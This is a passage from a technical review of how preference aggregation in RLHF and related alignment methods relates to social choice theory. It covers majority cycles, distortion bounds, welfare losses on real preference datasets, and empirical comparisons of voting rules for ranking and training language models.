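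There is little other evidence on disagreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large project to clean preference data using people and AI models, reports agreement rates for human annotation of 81% on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Its cleaning process corrects or gives less weight to labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model, so data cleaned this way would understate how often cycles occur in the original labels.

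Some studies count or construct cycles, but from AI feedback. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) measures inconsistency in the preferences of Llama 3 judges on two feedback datasets. Inconsistency in one judge's answers also differs from a majority cycle, which can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds test sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples from AI ratings by switching criteria, such as comparing one pair of responses on honesty and the next on helpfulness. These sets test whether a model can represent cycles, but their size does not indicate how common cycles are.

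Two papers on preferences about other things measure cycles differently. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) finds very few cyclic sets of three in most of its data on elections and jokes. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) finds that in five of seven datasets, more than half of the items belong to at least one cycle. Both results can hold for the same data. Among 100 items, each belongs to 4,851 sets of three, so if 0.06% of the sets are cyclic, the average item is still in about three cycles. The share of cyclic sets is the more useful measure, because with enough items nearly every one will be in a cycle.

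The rankings that Nasipuri and colleagues used give a rough upper limit on how often majority preferences over AI-written text form a cycle. In each of their elections, five people ranked the same four statements, so all six pairs have a majority. Any reward function produces a ranking, so it must reverse at least one majority preference in every election that has a cycle. Their better linear fit reversed about 1.4% of all majority preferences, an average of 0.08 per election, so at most about 8% of the elections can contain a cycle. The share is probably lower, since a linear reward is likely to reverse some majorities for other reasons. However, the statements were about topics under public deliberation, and people may disagree differently about medical advice or the tone of an email.

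## Welfare loss in the worst case and on real preferences

Even if majority cycles turn out to be rare in feedback on AI, and reward models seldom reverse a majority, the trained model may still serve people badly. The majority axioms depend on how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. Welfare is a second standard that accounts for strength of preference. It is the average utility people get from the response a rule selects, where utility is a number for how good the response is for a particular person. A rule can satisfy an axiom and still produce low welfare, or violate one while reducing welfare only slightly.

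Suppose ten people choose between A and B. Nine mildly prefer A, with a utility of 0.05 for A and 0 for B. The tenth strongly prefers B, with a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A. The average utility is 0.045 for A and 0.1 for B. Plurality, Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and the maximal lottery all select A, in line with Pareto optimality and both majority axioms, but B's average utility is more than twice as high.

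In the five-person colour example, violating Condorcet consistency can make the group as a whole better off. Borda selects red, although three of the five people rank blue first. Suppose everyone's first choice is worth 1 and their last choice 0. Blue then has a total utility of 3. Red has 2, plus three times the utility each blue supporter gets from red, their second choice. If that utility is more than a third, red has the higher total.

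### Distortion

A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule delivers. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average utility, and one with a distortion of 2 can deliver as little as half of it.

A rule that receives only rankings often has infinite distortion. Suppose three people rank four alternatives A > C > B > D, B > C > D > A and D > C > A > B. C beats each of the others by two votes to one and also has the highest Borda count, with 6 points against 4 for each of the others. But the rankings are consistent with everyone caring only about their first choice, in which case C is worth nothing to anybody, while any other alternative would make one person happy. The same rankings are also consistent with second choices being nearly as good as first choices, in which case C is by far the best option.

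Distortion also depends on which utilities are allowed. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) describes a degenerate case in which some people may care a lot and others not at all. Choosing one of m alternatives at random has a distortion of at most m, because it picks the best one time in m, and no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Researchers therefore usually put everyone's utilities on a fixed scale. Plurality then has the lowest distortion of any rule that doesn't randomize, while Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule still have infinite distortion. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang regard such results as a major drawback of the approach, since few social choice theorists would recommend plurality.

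### Bounds for Nash learning and RLHF

Gölz and colleagues get less pessimistic results by assuming that people choose with some randomness. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers a to b with probability

P(a ≻ b) = σ(k·(u(a) − u(b))),

where k is the same for everyone and measures how reliably choices follow utilities. Someone who barely cares will answer almost at random, so the choices reveal something about strength of preference.

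In the ten-person example, let k be 4.6, so that a person picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. The nine then choose A only 56% of the time, while the tenth chooses B 99% of the time. A's share of all choices falls from 90% to 50.2%. If A were worth 0.04 to the nine instead of 0.05, B would win.

The correction is incomplete because σ flattens out. A small utility gap d moves the choice probability away from one half by about k·d/4. At the same rate, a gap of 1 would move it by k/4, or 1.15 when k is 4.6, but it can only move it by 0.49. Per unit of utility, weak preferences therefore count up to 2.34 times as much as the strongest ones. In general, this factor is

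D(k) = (k/4) / (σ(k) − ½) = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

Gölz and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, the distortion of Nash learning is exactly D(k). The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Comparisons can overweight one policy's utility relative to another's by at most a factor of D(k), so the best policy's average utility is at most D(k) times the equilibrium policy's.

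They also prove that no method can guarantee anything better if each person supplies only one comparison. In their construction, one response out of many is worth 1 to a small minority and nothing to everyone else. Each of the other responses is worth a tiny amount to the majority and nothing to the minority. The group sizes are set so that the two responses in any comparison are equally likely to win. The special response has nearly D(k) times the average utility of any other, but the data look the same whichever response is special, so no method can identify it better than chance. The ten-person example is close to this limit. If A is worth just under 0.048 to the nine, A and B tie, and B's average utility is 2.3 times A's.

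The table shows how the guarantees depend on k. The last column is an upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty, when it selects the Borda winner.

| Chance of choosing the worst response over the best | k | Nash learning, D(k) | RLHF, at most D(k)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

Gölz and colleagues use the middle row as their example and call 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee. But the 1% is an assumption. The guarantee gets worse as people answer more reliably, because reliable answers reveal less about how much they care. For large k, RLHF's distortion is at least about k, twice that of Nash learning.

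RLHF can do far worse when training has to keep the model close to the original one. Suppose that 96.5% of people value response c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0, that the other 3.5% value only b, at 1, and that almost all the comparisons in the data involve c. With k at 4.6, both a and b lose to c about 96% of the time, but b wins slightly more often than a because the 3.5% strongly prefer it to c. The reward model therefore scores b above a. This is harmless if the trained model can answer c. But if the original model almost never produces c, and produces a and b equally often, a limit on KL divergence can keep c rare, so that the trained model mostly chooses between a and b. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to b, even though b's average utility is 0.035 and a's is six times as high.

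Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in examples of this kind grows exponentially with k. If the developer can choose which pairs to compare, instead of drawing the two responses independently, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Nash learning keeps its guarantee D(k) however the developer samples the pairs. Halpern and colleagues note that this guarantee holds for any strength of KL penalty when Nash learning is compared with policies that stay equally close to the original model.

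The bad cases for RLHF depend on a mismatch between the compared responses and those the original model produces. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a later result by Kazusato Oko and colleagues for the case without this mismatch. If both responses in each comparison come from the original model and the developer caps the fitted rewards, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to k, as it does for Nash learning. The choice of comparison data can therefore matter as much for welfare as the choice between RLHF and Nash learning.

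### Typical losses

Distortion is more informative than a pass or fail on an axiom because it measures the size of a failure. But like an axiom, it concerns the worst case, so a single unfavourable population determines its value.

A rule's worst case can be a misleading guide to its average performance. Borda has infinite distortion on rankings, but it maximizes expected average utility if each person's utilities are independent random draws, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) reviews this result and extends it to other measures of welfare. With four alternatives, a person's utilities, sorted from highest to lowest, average 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. These averages are equally spaced, like Borda's points, so the alternative with the highest Borda count also has the highest expected total utility. If people care mostly about their first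 choice, the spacing is unequal and a rule closer to plurality does better.

Even the voting rule that does best on average may lose a lot of welfare. In *Beyond the worst case*, Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023) draw everyone's values independently from a common distribution and find that all voting rules have high distortion on average. When each alternative is worth either 1 or 0 to a person, part of the difficulty is that a ranking doesn't show which alternatives are worth 1. They show that, in this case, asking each person one numerical question is enough to get close to the best possible average distortion.

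Brodkey and colleagues measured distortion by treating 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities. They gave each method one simulated comparison per person in the training group and measured welfare on people outside that group. In the main test, the simulated choices always favored the coffee the person had rated higher, so k was infinite and the theory offered no guarantee. Nash learning still had a distortion of 1.005, a welfare loss of about half a percent compared with the best single lottery within the same KL limit. This agrees with the German survey data on politicians, where most rules usually elected the candidate with the highest total rating.

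Some groups lost more than that average. Brodkey and colleagues also compared the welfare of each of six overlapping groups with what the best lottery for that group would give. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning, compared with 1.12 when coffees were served at random. Learning from everyone's choices raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups whose tastes differed from the majority's, including people over 45 and people who knew less about coffee. The researchers chose some of the groups because their preferences differed, so 1.28 isn't an estimate for a typical group. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among all the answers a language model could give.

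### Pooled RLHF as a randomly chosen labeler

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study how RLHF affects each person's welfare. They use the linear model of Ge and colleagues, in which a vector, θₙ, determines person n's utilities. A query offers two responses whose features differ by α, so person n gains α·θₙ from getting the first response instead of the second. The trained model has its own vector, θ, and gives the first response with probability σ(α·θ). Person n's welfare is the average over queries of

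(α·θₙ) · (σ(α·θ) − ½).

A model that tosses a coin on every query gives everyone a welfare of zero.

RLHF fits θ to everyone's pooled labels. Let μ be the share of labels that favour the first response to a query. In the derivation of the Borda count, the fit matched each response's total wins. Here it matches a total for each feature:

average of σ(α·θ)·α = average of μ·α.

A person's welfare depends on the model only through the left-hand side, so it would be the same if the model picked a labeler at random for each query and copied their choice, giving the first response with probability μ. The trained model may answer particular queries quite differently from a random labeler, but the differences cancel out in each person's welfare.

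The equivalence assumes that users ask the same mix of queries as in the training data and that the model answers with the fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities. RLHF produces these probabilities when the two responses are equally likely at the start and the KL setting β from the start of the report is 1. With a weaker KL penalty, the model would give the higher-scoring response more often than a random labeler would.

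If people always choose the response they prefer, and each person is equally likely to label any query, the random labeler becomes a random dictatorship, in which a lottery picks one person whose preferences determine the outcome. Random dictatorship is strategyproof, because a person's answers matter only if the lottery picks them, and honest answers then give them what they want. It also respects unanimous preferences. However, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when labels are noisy, a labeler can gain by exaggerating, because more decisive answers pull the fitted model further toward that labeler's preferences.

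Random dictatorship does poorly on the majority axioms, since a 60% majority gets its preferred option only 60% of the time. It can also produce low welfare. In the ten-person example, it selects A 90% of the time, which gives a lower average utility than tossing a coin.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the distortion of random dictatorship has no upper limit. Suppose one person strongly prefers formal answers, nine mildly prefer casual ones, and these preferences cancel exactly in the average. All ten also have a very slight preference for short answers. Total welfare then depends only on length. But the person picked at random cares far more about tone, so if tone and length are unrelated, the chosen answers will hardly be shorter than average. The fraction of the possible welfare that random dictatorship achieves shrinks as the shared preference for short answers gets weaker.

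### Losses on four sets of human choices

To see how much welfare random dictatorship loses on real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a vector to each person's choices in four datasets. People chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, which of two organisations should receive donated food, which of two groups to save in the Moral Machine's trolley problems, and which language model responses they preferred in the Community Alignment data. The last dataset includes 2,387 annotators with at least 20 comparisons each, and represents responses by 15 interpretable features.

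The loss in the table is the share of the best achievable welfare that is lost under random dictatorship, with the welfare of the coin toss set to zero. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query. The last column shows how often the fitted vectors predicted choices that were not used to fit them.

| Choices | Welfare loss | Majority margin | Correct predictions |
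|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that the loss is limited because the worst-case pattern, in which a few strong preferences oppose many weak ones, doesn't generally arise in these data. The loss is limited compared with an unbounded ratio, but a rule that gives up two fifths of the possible improvement still isn't a good rule.

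The majority margins help explain the figures. If every query had the same total stakes, and the majority always favoured the response with the higher total utility, the loss would be one minus the margin, or between 34% and 59% in these datasets. The actual losses are smaller, so people agree more on queries where more is at stake. This is partly arithmetic, because when people disagree, their opposing preferences cancel and leave little total utility to lose.

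Another explanation that Wojtowicz and colleagues offer fits the results less well. They find that people in the kidney and food data mostly agree about which features are good but disagree about how much each one matters, while people in the other two datasets disagree about both. But the loss is larger for food distribution than for Community Alignment. People who agree that both distance and poverty matter can still split evenly on a query that trades one against the other. The food data also come from only 19 people.

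### Annotators who lose and the cost of protecting them

Under RLHF, random dictatorship, and the utilitarian optimum (the policy that maximizes total welfare), some Community Alignment annotators have negative welfare, meaning that a coin toss between the two responses would serve them better than the trained model. The welfare gap between the best-off and worst-off annotators widens as choices become more deterministic. When choices are nearly deterministic, random dictatorship distributes welfare most evenly of the three on all four datasets. RLHF ranks second but is much less even, presumably because the two are equivalent only when all annotators label the same queries, which they did not do here.

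A developer can rule out serious harm by maximizing total welfare under the constraint that no one's welfare falls below a set floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the solution still maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, but with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Each person's extra weight equals the rate at which total welfare falls as that person's floor rises. As the floor rises for everyone, each further increase of the same size reduces total welfare by at least as much as the one before.

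The ten-person example shows how much a floor on individual utility can reduce average utility. Always selecting B raises average utility by 0.0275 over a coin toss but leaves nine of the ten people 0.025 worse off each. If nobody may lose more than 0.01, the rule can select B at most 70% of the time and keeps only 40% of the gain. If nobody may lose anything, only the coin toss is allowed and the whole gain disappears. Floors usually reduce average utility less when the model answers many queries, because someone who loses on one can gain on another.

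On the Community Alignment data, the floors prevent harm to annotators but lower average welfare, and the loss grows as the floor approaches zero. Most of this loss comes from a few people with unusual preferences. If one of them had not taken part, that person's floor would not apply and everyone else would be better off. This gives a developer an awkward incentive to recruit annotators who agree with each other, since a floor for all annotators then reduces average welfare least.

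If only the worst-off person's welfare matters, a different rule is best. Armstrong and Mattei report that, with random utilities, anti-plurality, which counts only last places, does best among rules that give points by rank. In Plassmann and Tideman's simulations, it elected the Condorcet winner even less often than plurality did.

### Comparing utilities and fitting preferences

All these results add up different people's utilities, which requires the interpersonal comparisons that Arrow excluded and Sen defended. If the tenth person's preference for B were worth 0.4 instead of 1, A would have the higher average, but a single choice between A and B would look much the same.

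Each study therefore needs an assumption about scale. Brodkey and colleagues assume that one step on the coffee rating scale is worth the same to everyone. Gölz and colleagues assume a single k, which implies that anyone who chooses more consistently cares more. Wojtowicz and colleagues make a similar assumption when they fit individual vectors, since more consistent answers produce a longer vector and larger utilities. But people may also answer inconsistently because they are tired or find the question hard. The fitting method also applies the same penalty on large weights to everyone, so a person who answered more questions will tend to get larger fitted utilities than an equally consistent person who answered fewer.

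Distortion also depends on where the utility scale puts zero. If everyone in the ten-person example gets one extra unit of utility from each alternative, the ratio between B and A falls from 2.2 to 1.05, although nobody's preference has changed. The losses in the table avoid this problem because they are measured relative to a coin toss, but this also means they can't be compared with the bound of 2.34.

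To test whether the linear model distorts their results, Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared terms to each person's utility. The added terms clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation. If the more flexible model were right, decisions based on the linear model would lose about 1% of welfare in kidney allocation and at most 4% in the other datasets. These small losses suggest that leaving out curvature does little harm, but the test cannot detect features missing from the model or correct errors in how it scales one person's utility relative to another's.

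The Moral Machine result is the least reliable. In a sample of 200 participants, the linear model predicted only 60% of choices correctly. Its average log loss was 1.005, compared with 0.693 for assigning 50% to every option, so the fitted preferences gave probabilities that were much too extreme. Such errors make people look more divided than they are, so the welfare loss of 41.8% is probably too high.

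The kidney data are better because they include repeated questions. People changed their answers on 6.9% of the repeated comparisons, so no model of a fixed preference could predict more than 93.1% of those choices, and the linear model predicted 89.9%. Repeating some questions when collecting feedback on language models would also show how much of the apparent disagreement between annotators comes from individual annotators answering inconsistently.

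## Alignment objectives compared on the same preference data

The most direct way to test whether the choice of aggregation rule matters is to apply different rules to the same preferences and compare the results. On real data, researchers have done this mainly by ranking already trained AI models. The experiments that train or fit models under different rules are small and use synthetic preferences.

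### Rankings of a few models

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, treated each task in a benchmark as a voter whose ballot ranks AI agents by their scores on that task. In one test, they ranked eight agents on 54 Atari games. No two games gave the same ranking, yet all nine voting rules put Rainbow first, and five of the rules agreed on the whole ranking. Only A3C changed position relative to the others, coming second under plurality, which rewards its many outright wins, and fifth under Borda and Copeland.

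They also ranked 25 language models on eight tasks, and GPT-4 came first under every rule. For the full ranking they proposed iterated maximal lotteries, which computes a maximal lottery, removes every model with a positive probability, and repeats with the rest. In each of the first six rounds, the lottery put all its probability on one model, the Condorcet winner among those remaining. In the seventh, one model had a probability of 0.56 and another 0.43, because no remaining model beat all the others. A ranking by average score would not show whether a model beat all those ranked below it.

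Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, found similar agreement between rules when they ranked five versions of Meta's Llama model. One version had no preference training. The other four each learned from different people's preferences in PRISM, the feedback dataset described earlier.

- Hard Panel used 145 annotators, drawn by a lottery that roughly matches US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. Choosing a representative panel by lottery is called sortition.
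- US-Rep used the 230 annotators in PRISM's own representative US sample.
- Soft Panel used all 1,394 annotators, each weighted by their chance of selection in the lottery.
- Full PRISM used everyone's comparisons without weights.

All four used direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the language model instead of training a separate reward model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then ranked the five versions' answers to 3,000 questions, five times each. The questions came from 75 principles that a representative group of about 1,000 US adults helped write. The table gives each version's average Borda count per ranking (from 0 to 4) for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

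| Version | Comparisons | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Full PRISM | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

All six aggregation methods in the study gave this order at all three sizes, but the methods are not independent. The study's "Copeland" score adds up wins minus losses over individual rankings, instead of counting the majorities that a version wins, so it is the Borda count on a different scale. The Bradley-Terry fit used one verdict for each question and pair. Every pair was compared equally often, so the fit ranks the versions by their total wins, which is the Borda count on slightly different votes. The Mallows model's most likely central ranking is always the Kemeny ranking. That leaves roughly three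 separate methods: Borda, Kemeny and Plackett-Luce, which fits the Luce model to whole rankings.

The choice of annotators did affect how well the versions performed. At the largest size, Hard Panel's answer ranked above Full PRISM's 61.8% of the time. Sana and colleagues attribute this to demographic representativeness, but their own proof gives a reason to doubt this. It shows that Soft Panel's training objective equals the average of Hard Panel's objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. If representativeness were the main cause, Soft Panel should do about as well as Hard Panel. Instead, its win rate against Full PRISM is only 52.0%.

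Repetition is another possible cause. Every trained version had the same number of training steps, so training went through each comparison about 20 times for Hard Panel, about 12 times for US-Rep, and only twice for the other two. The final scores follow the same order. Sana and colleagues retrained Hard Panel and US-Rep for fewer steps and the order did not change, but training still went through each comparison about 12 and 7 times, respectively. A version trained on 145 annotators chosen without quotas would help separate the two explanations.

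All four trained versions used the same Bradley-Terry loss, and Sana and colleagues varied the aggregation rule only when they ranked the finished models. The study therefore shows that several rules can rank the same model first out of five, but it doesn't compare the models those rules would produce as training objectives.

### One winner overall and different winners by group

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where people enter a prompt and vote between two AI models' answers. Lanctot and colleagues applied voting methods to its data in 2023. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used about 37,000 newer votes on 23 models, cast between April and July 2025. With these votes, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

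A maximal lottery computed from pooled votes can depend heavily on who voted. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' examples, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers differ only in preferring model 3 to model 1, also by 80% to 20%, so their preferences form a cycle. If 51% of voters are English speakers, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 overall, and the lottery always selects model 1. If 49% are English speakers, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery selects each of them about 49.5% of the time.

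Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the worst result over a set of possible populations. Let M(w) be the matrix of majority margins when the groups have weights w. The robust lottery is the distribution p that maximizes

the minimum, over all permitted weights w and all opposing lotteries q, of pᵀM(w)q.

This is the ordinary maximal lottery if only the observed weights are allowed. Allowing all weights requires the lottery to do as well as possible in the group where it does worst.

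In the two-language example with all weights permitted, the robust lottery selects model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third of the time. It wins at least 40% of comparisons against any model in either group, whereas always selecting model 1 would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. But 80% of each group prefer model 1 to model 2, so the lottery sometimes gives people a model that most of them like less than model 1. It includes model 2 only because model 2 beats model 3, which most Spanish speakers prefer to model 1. When a provider can tell which group a user belongs to, for example from the language of the prompt, choosing a separate model for each group would avoid this compromise.

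On the LMArena votes, the robust lottery for four languages split its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. As Khalaf and colleagues allowed a wider range of weights, the win rate on held-out test votes rose in the worst-off language and fell slightly in the best-served ones. The gap in overall win rate between the fitting and test votes also shrank, from about 6 percentage points to 2, so part of the ordinary lottery's apparent advantage came from overfitting.

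The evidence that particular models win in one language and lose in another is weaker. The groups disagreed most about Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. English speakers preferred Opus, and the other three groups preferred Gemini. But this pair received only 5 votes from Chinese prompts, 10 from Russian and 17 from Polish. If two models were equally good in every language, the three smaller groups would all disagree with the English speakers about one time in eight by chance. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so some such reversals would appear even if the groups' preferences didn't really differ.

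### Loss functions for Copeland and Kemeny

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose two loss functions to replace the Bradley-Terry loss when a developer wants a different voting rule. Let Δ = r(a) − r(b) be the gap between two responses' scores, and let y be +1 if the annotator chose a and −1 if they chose b. The losses are

Soft Kemeny: σ(−yΔ/τ)

Soft Copeland: −y · tanh(β · (σ(Δ/τ) − ½)) + (λ/2) · Δ².

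The soft Kemeny loss is close to 0 when the scores clearly agree with the label and close to 1 when they clearly disagree. As τ shrinks, the loss becomes a count of disagreements, which the Kemeny rule minimizes. In the colour example, the ranking blue > red > green disagrees with each person on an average of 0.8 pairs, compared with 1.0 for red > blue > green. Soft Kemeny therefore puts blue first, while the Bradley-Terry loss puts red first.

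The case for Soft Copeland is incomplete. An and colleagues prove that for a single pair of responses, minimizing this loss scores the majority's choice higher. That result doesn't settle how the loss ranks several responses, because the Bradley-Terry loss also favors the majority's choice in a single pair, yet produces the Borda ranking over several. They also prove that a soft score converges to a Copeland count, but the count uses wins under the fitted rewards rather than the voters' preferences.

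With several responses, the Soft Copeland loss does not generally produce the Copeland rule. Averaged over annotators, its first term for a pair is the majority margin M(a, b) times −s(Δ), where s is the tanh expression. If β is large and λ is tiny, s is close to +1 or −1, depending on which response scores higher. Minimizing the total then gives the Kemeny ranking, which agrees with the most individual votes. If λ is large, the scores stay close together and s is nearly linear. Each response's best score is then proportional to the sum of its majority margins, which gives the Borda ranking. In the earlier 23-voter profile, the loss puts B first when λ is tiny and C first when it is large, while the Copeland rule declares a three-way tie. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to majority labels is still the simpler way to implement Copeland.

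According to An and colleagues, all three losses satisfy unanimity and violate independence, and the two new ones satisfy Condorcet consistency. Their table lists Soft Kemeny as failing to elect an alternative that a majority ranks first, but this must be a mistake, because such an alternative is always the Condorcet winner. The guarantees also depend on the reward model being able to produce the ranking the rule selects. Ge and colleagues showed that even the Kemeny rule can violate unanimity when rewards are linear.

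The new losses are harder to train with. Suppose the model scores the losing response 5 points above the winner. With τ = 1, the Bradley-Terry loss falls at a rate of 0.99 per point as this gap narrows, but Soft Kemeny falls at a rate of only 0.007. Training with Soft Kemeny therefore barely corrects a confident mistake, and lowering τ to approximate the Kemeny rule more closely makes this worse. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, neither new loss is convex, so training can also settle on scores that no small change improves, even though a very different ranking would be better. Soft Copeland needs its λ term to keep the scores from growing without limit, but the size of λ affects which voting rule it approximates. An and colleagues do not study how training behaves in practice, and their theorems concern only the scores that minimize each loss.

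The experiments use synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate score for each alternative and no language model. Soft Kemeny came closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley-Terry did, and it always selected the Condorcet winner when the data mixed groups with different preferences. Soft Copeland also selected the Condorcet winner when the majorities were stable, but it was erratic near ties. Bradley-Terry often missed the Condorcet winner.

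An and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry stayed far from the Kemeny ranking in all four types of population, even the three in which every alternative has a fixed utility. If people choose the better alternative more often when the utility gap is larger, and every pair is equally common, then Borda and Kemeny both rank the alternatives by utility, and an exact Bradley-Terry fit should give the same ranking. The distance reported in those three populations probably reflects noise or incomplete fitting, so the rules may differ less than the experiments suggest.

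### Training a model toward a maximal lottery

In their colour experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a language model on the same preferences under two objectives. The model trained with RLHF chose red, while the model trained with the self-play method chose blue, the majority's choice.

The self-play method rewards each answer by how often people would prefer it to the model's other answers. If the model starts by giving the three colours equally often, red wins 63% of its comparisons, blue 57% and green 30%, counting a tie as half a win. Red has the highest reward at first, and it also has the highest Borda count. But the model soon gives green less often, so red has fewer of the comparisons it always wins. Once green makes up less than a fifth of the answers, blue wins more often than red, and training starts to favour blue. In RLHF, the reward model's scores are fixed before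 the model is trained on them, so red keeps its advantage even after green has disappeared.

The two training runs also differed in ways unrelated to the objective. The self-play run lasted 30 passes instead of 4, included a bonus for varied answers, and drew 10% of each batch evenly from the three colours. It looked up the preference shares directly in the data, while the RLHF run learned a reward model. These differences probably matter little in the example with a majority winner, because the bonus and the even sampling both favour variety, yet the self-play model still answered blue almost every time.

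They matter more for the cycle, where self-play gave the three colours about equal probabilities, because a bonus for variety also pushes the model towards an even split. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of that split came from the lottery objective. A cycle with unequal majorities would be a better test. For example, the maximal lottery for the 23-voter profile has very unequal probabilities, which a bonus for variety would not produce.

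### Many responses to one prompt

Two rules that rank a handful of models the same way may still train models that behave differently, because a ranking averages over thousands of prompts. Suppose two rules select different responses on 5% of prompts. If a judge always prefers the same rule's choice on those prompts, and ties count as half a win, the model trained with that rule has an overall win rate of only 52.5%. A leaderboard would show the two models as nearly equal, even though one gave the worse answer on every prompt where they differed.

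Training also involves far more alternatives, most of which nobody compares directly. Lanctot and colleagues come closest to testing this with data from the board game Diplomacy. The data cover about 31,000 seven-player games and 53,000 human players, so fewer than one pair of players in a thousand ever met. They used most of the games to rank the players under several rules, then predicted the order of finish in 3,000 others. Copeland made the fewest errors, and approval voting also did significantly better than Elo, the rating system used in chess. Elo uses the same kind of formula as the Bradley-Terry model, so it should rank players much as Borda does when every pair is compared equally often. With the sparse comparisons in these data, Borda did significantly worse than Elo.

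The experiment shows that the choice of rule can matter when there are many alternatives and few comparisons, even though the same researchers found almost complete agreement between rules on eight Atari agents. It does not show that Copeland would be the best rule for human feedback, because Diplomacy results have a right answer in a way that disputes about values do not.

The majority axioms may also offer little guidance when there are so many possible responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues concede that a single response is unlikely to beat every other possible text by majority. They suggest using the Smith set instead, which is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside it. For a request to summarize the French Revolution, this might be a collection of good summaries. A rule that always selects from the Smith set would at least avoid responses that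 lose to every member of it. But the set can be large, and rules can still disagree about which member to choose. In the 23-voter profile, the set contains all three alternatives, so it includes both Kemeny's choice of B and Borda's choice of C.

### Choosing a rule by its consistency

In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose using the votes to choose between rules. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, randomly splits the voters into two groups and applies each candidate rule to both. It then counts the pairs of alternatives that the two rankings order differently, with ties counting as half. After many random splits, it selects the rule with the lowest average count. The idea is that a good rule should give a similar result when the vote is repeated with different people.

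In the worked example, a third of the voters rank three alternatives a > b > c, a third rank them a > c > b, and a third rank them b > c > a. The candidate rules are plurality and veto (also called anti-plurality). Alternative a has two thirds of the first places, b has one third and c has none, so both halves of a large electorate will almost always give the plurality ranking a, b, c. But each alternative has exactly a third of the last places overall. If a has fewer last places than b in one half, it must have more in the other, so veto reverses the order of nearly every pair between the halves, and the method selects plurality.

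The method still relies on axioms. A rule that always returned the same ranking would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all voters and all alternatives equally. They also prove that if every candidate rule satisfies unanimity, the combined procedure does too, and the same holds for Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. A developer could therefore use axioms to draw up a shortlist and the data to choose from it. Monotonicity does not carry over, because moving an alternative up in some voters' rankings can change which rule the method selects, and the new rule may rank that alternative lower.

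When Berker and colleagues generated rankings from known statistical models, the method selected the rule most likely to recover the true ranking, if that rule was available. On real data from peer review, contests and elections, it sometimes found rules much more consistent than the ones in use. In a 2024 competition that scored rules by one measure of voters' welfare, their entry was not tuned for that measure but achieved 99.71% of the utility of a competing method designed for it.

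Consistency still cannot show whether red or blue is the better answer in the colour example. With 100 people in the same proportions, the rankings from the two halves differ on an average of about 0.18 pairs under Borda and 0.09 under Copeland, so the method would select Copeland and put blue first. If the group that ranks red first grew from 40% to 45%, the averages would be about 0.02 for Borda and 0.64 for Copeland, and the method would put red first, even though blue would still be the Condorcet winner with 55% support. The method selects the rule whose result is further from changing, which need not be the fairer rule. With 1,000 people in the original proportions, both rules would almost always give the same ranking in both halves, so the tiny difference between them would be a poor reason to choose either.

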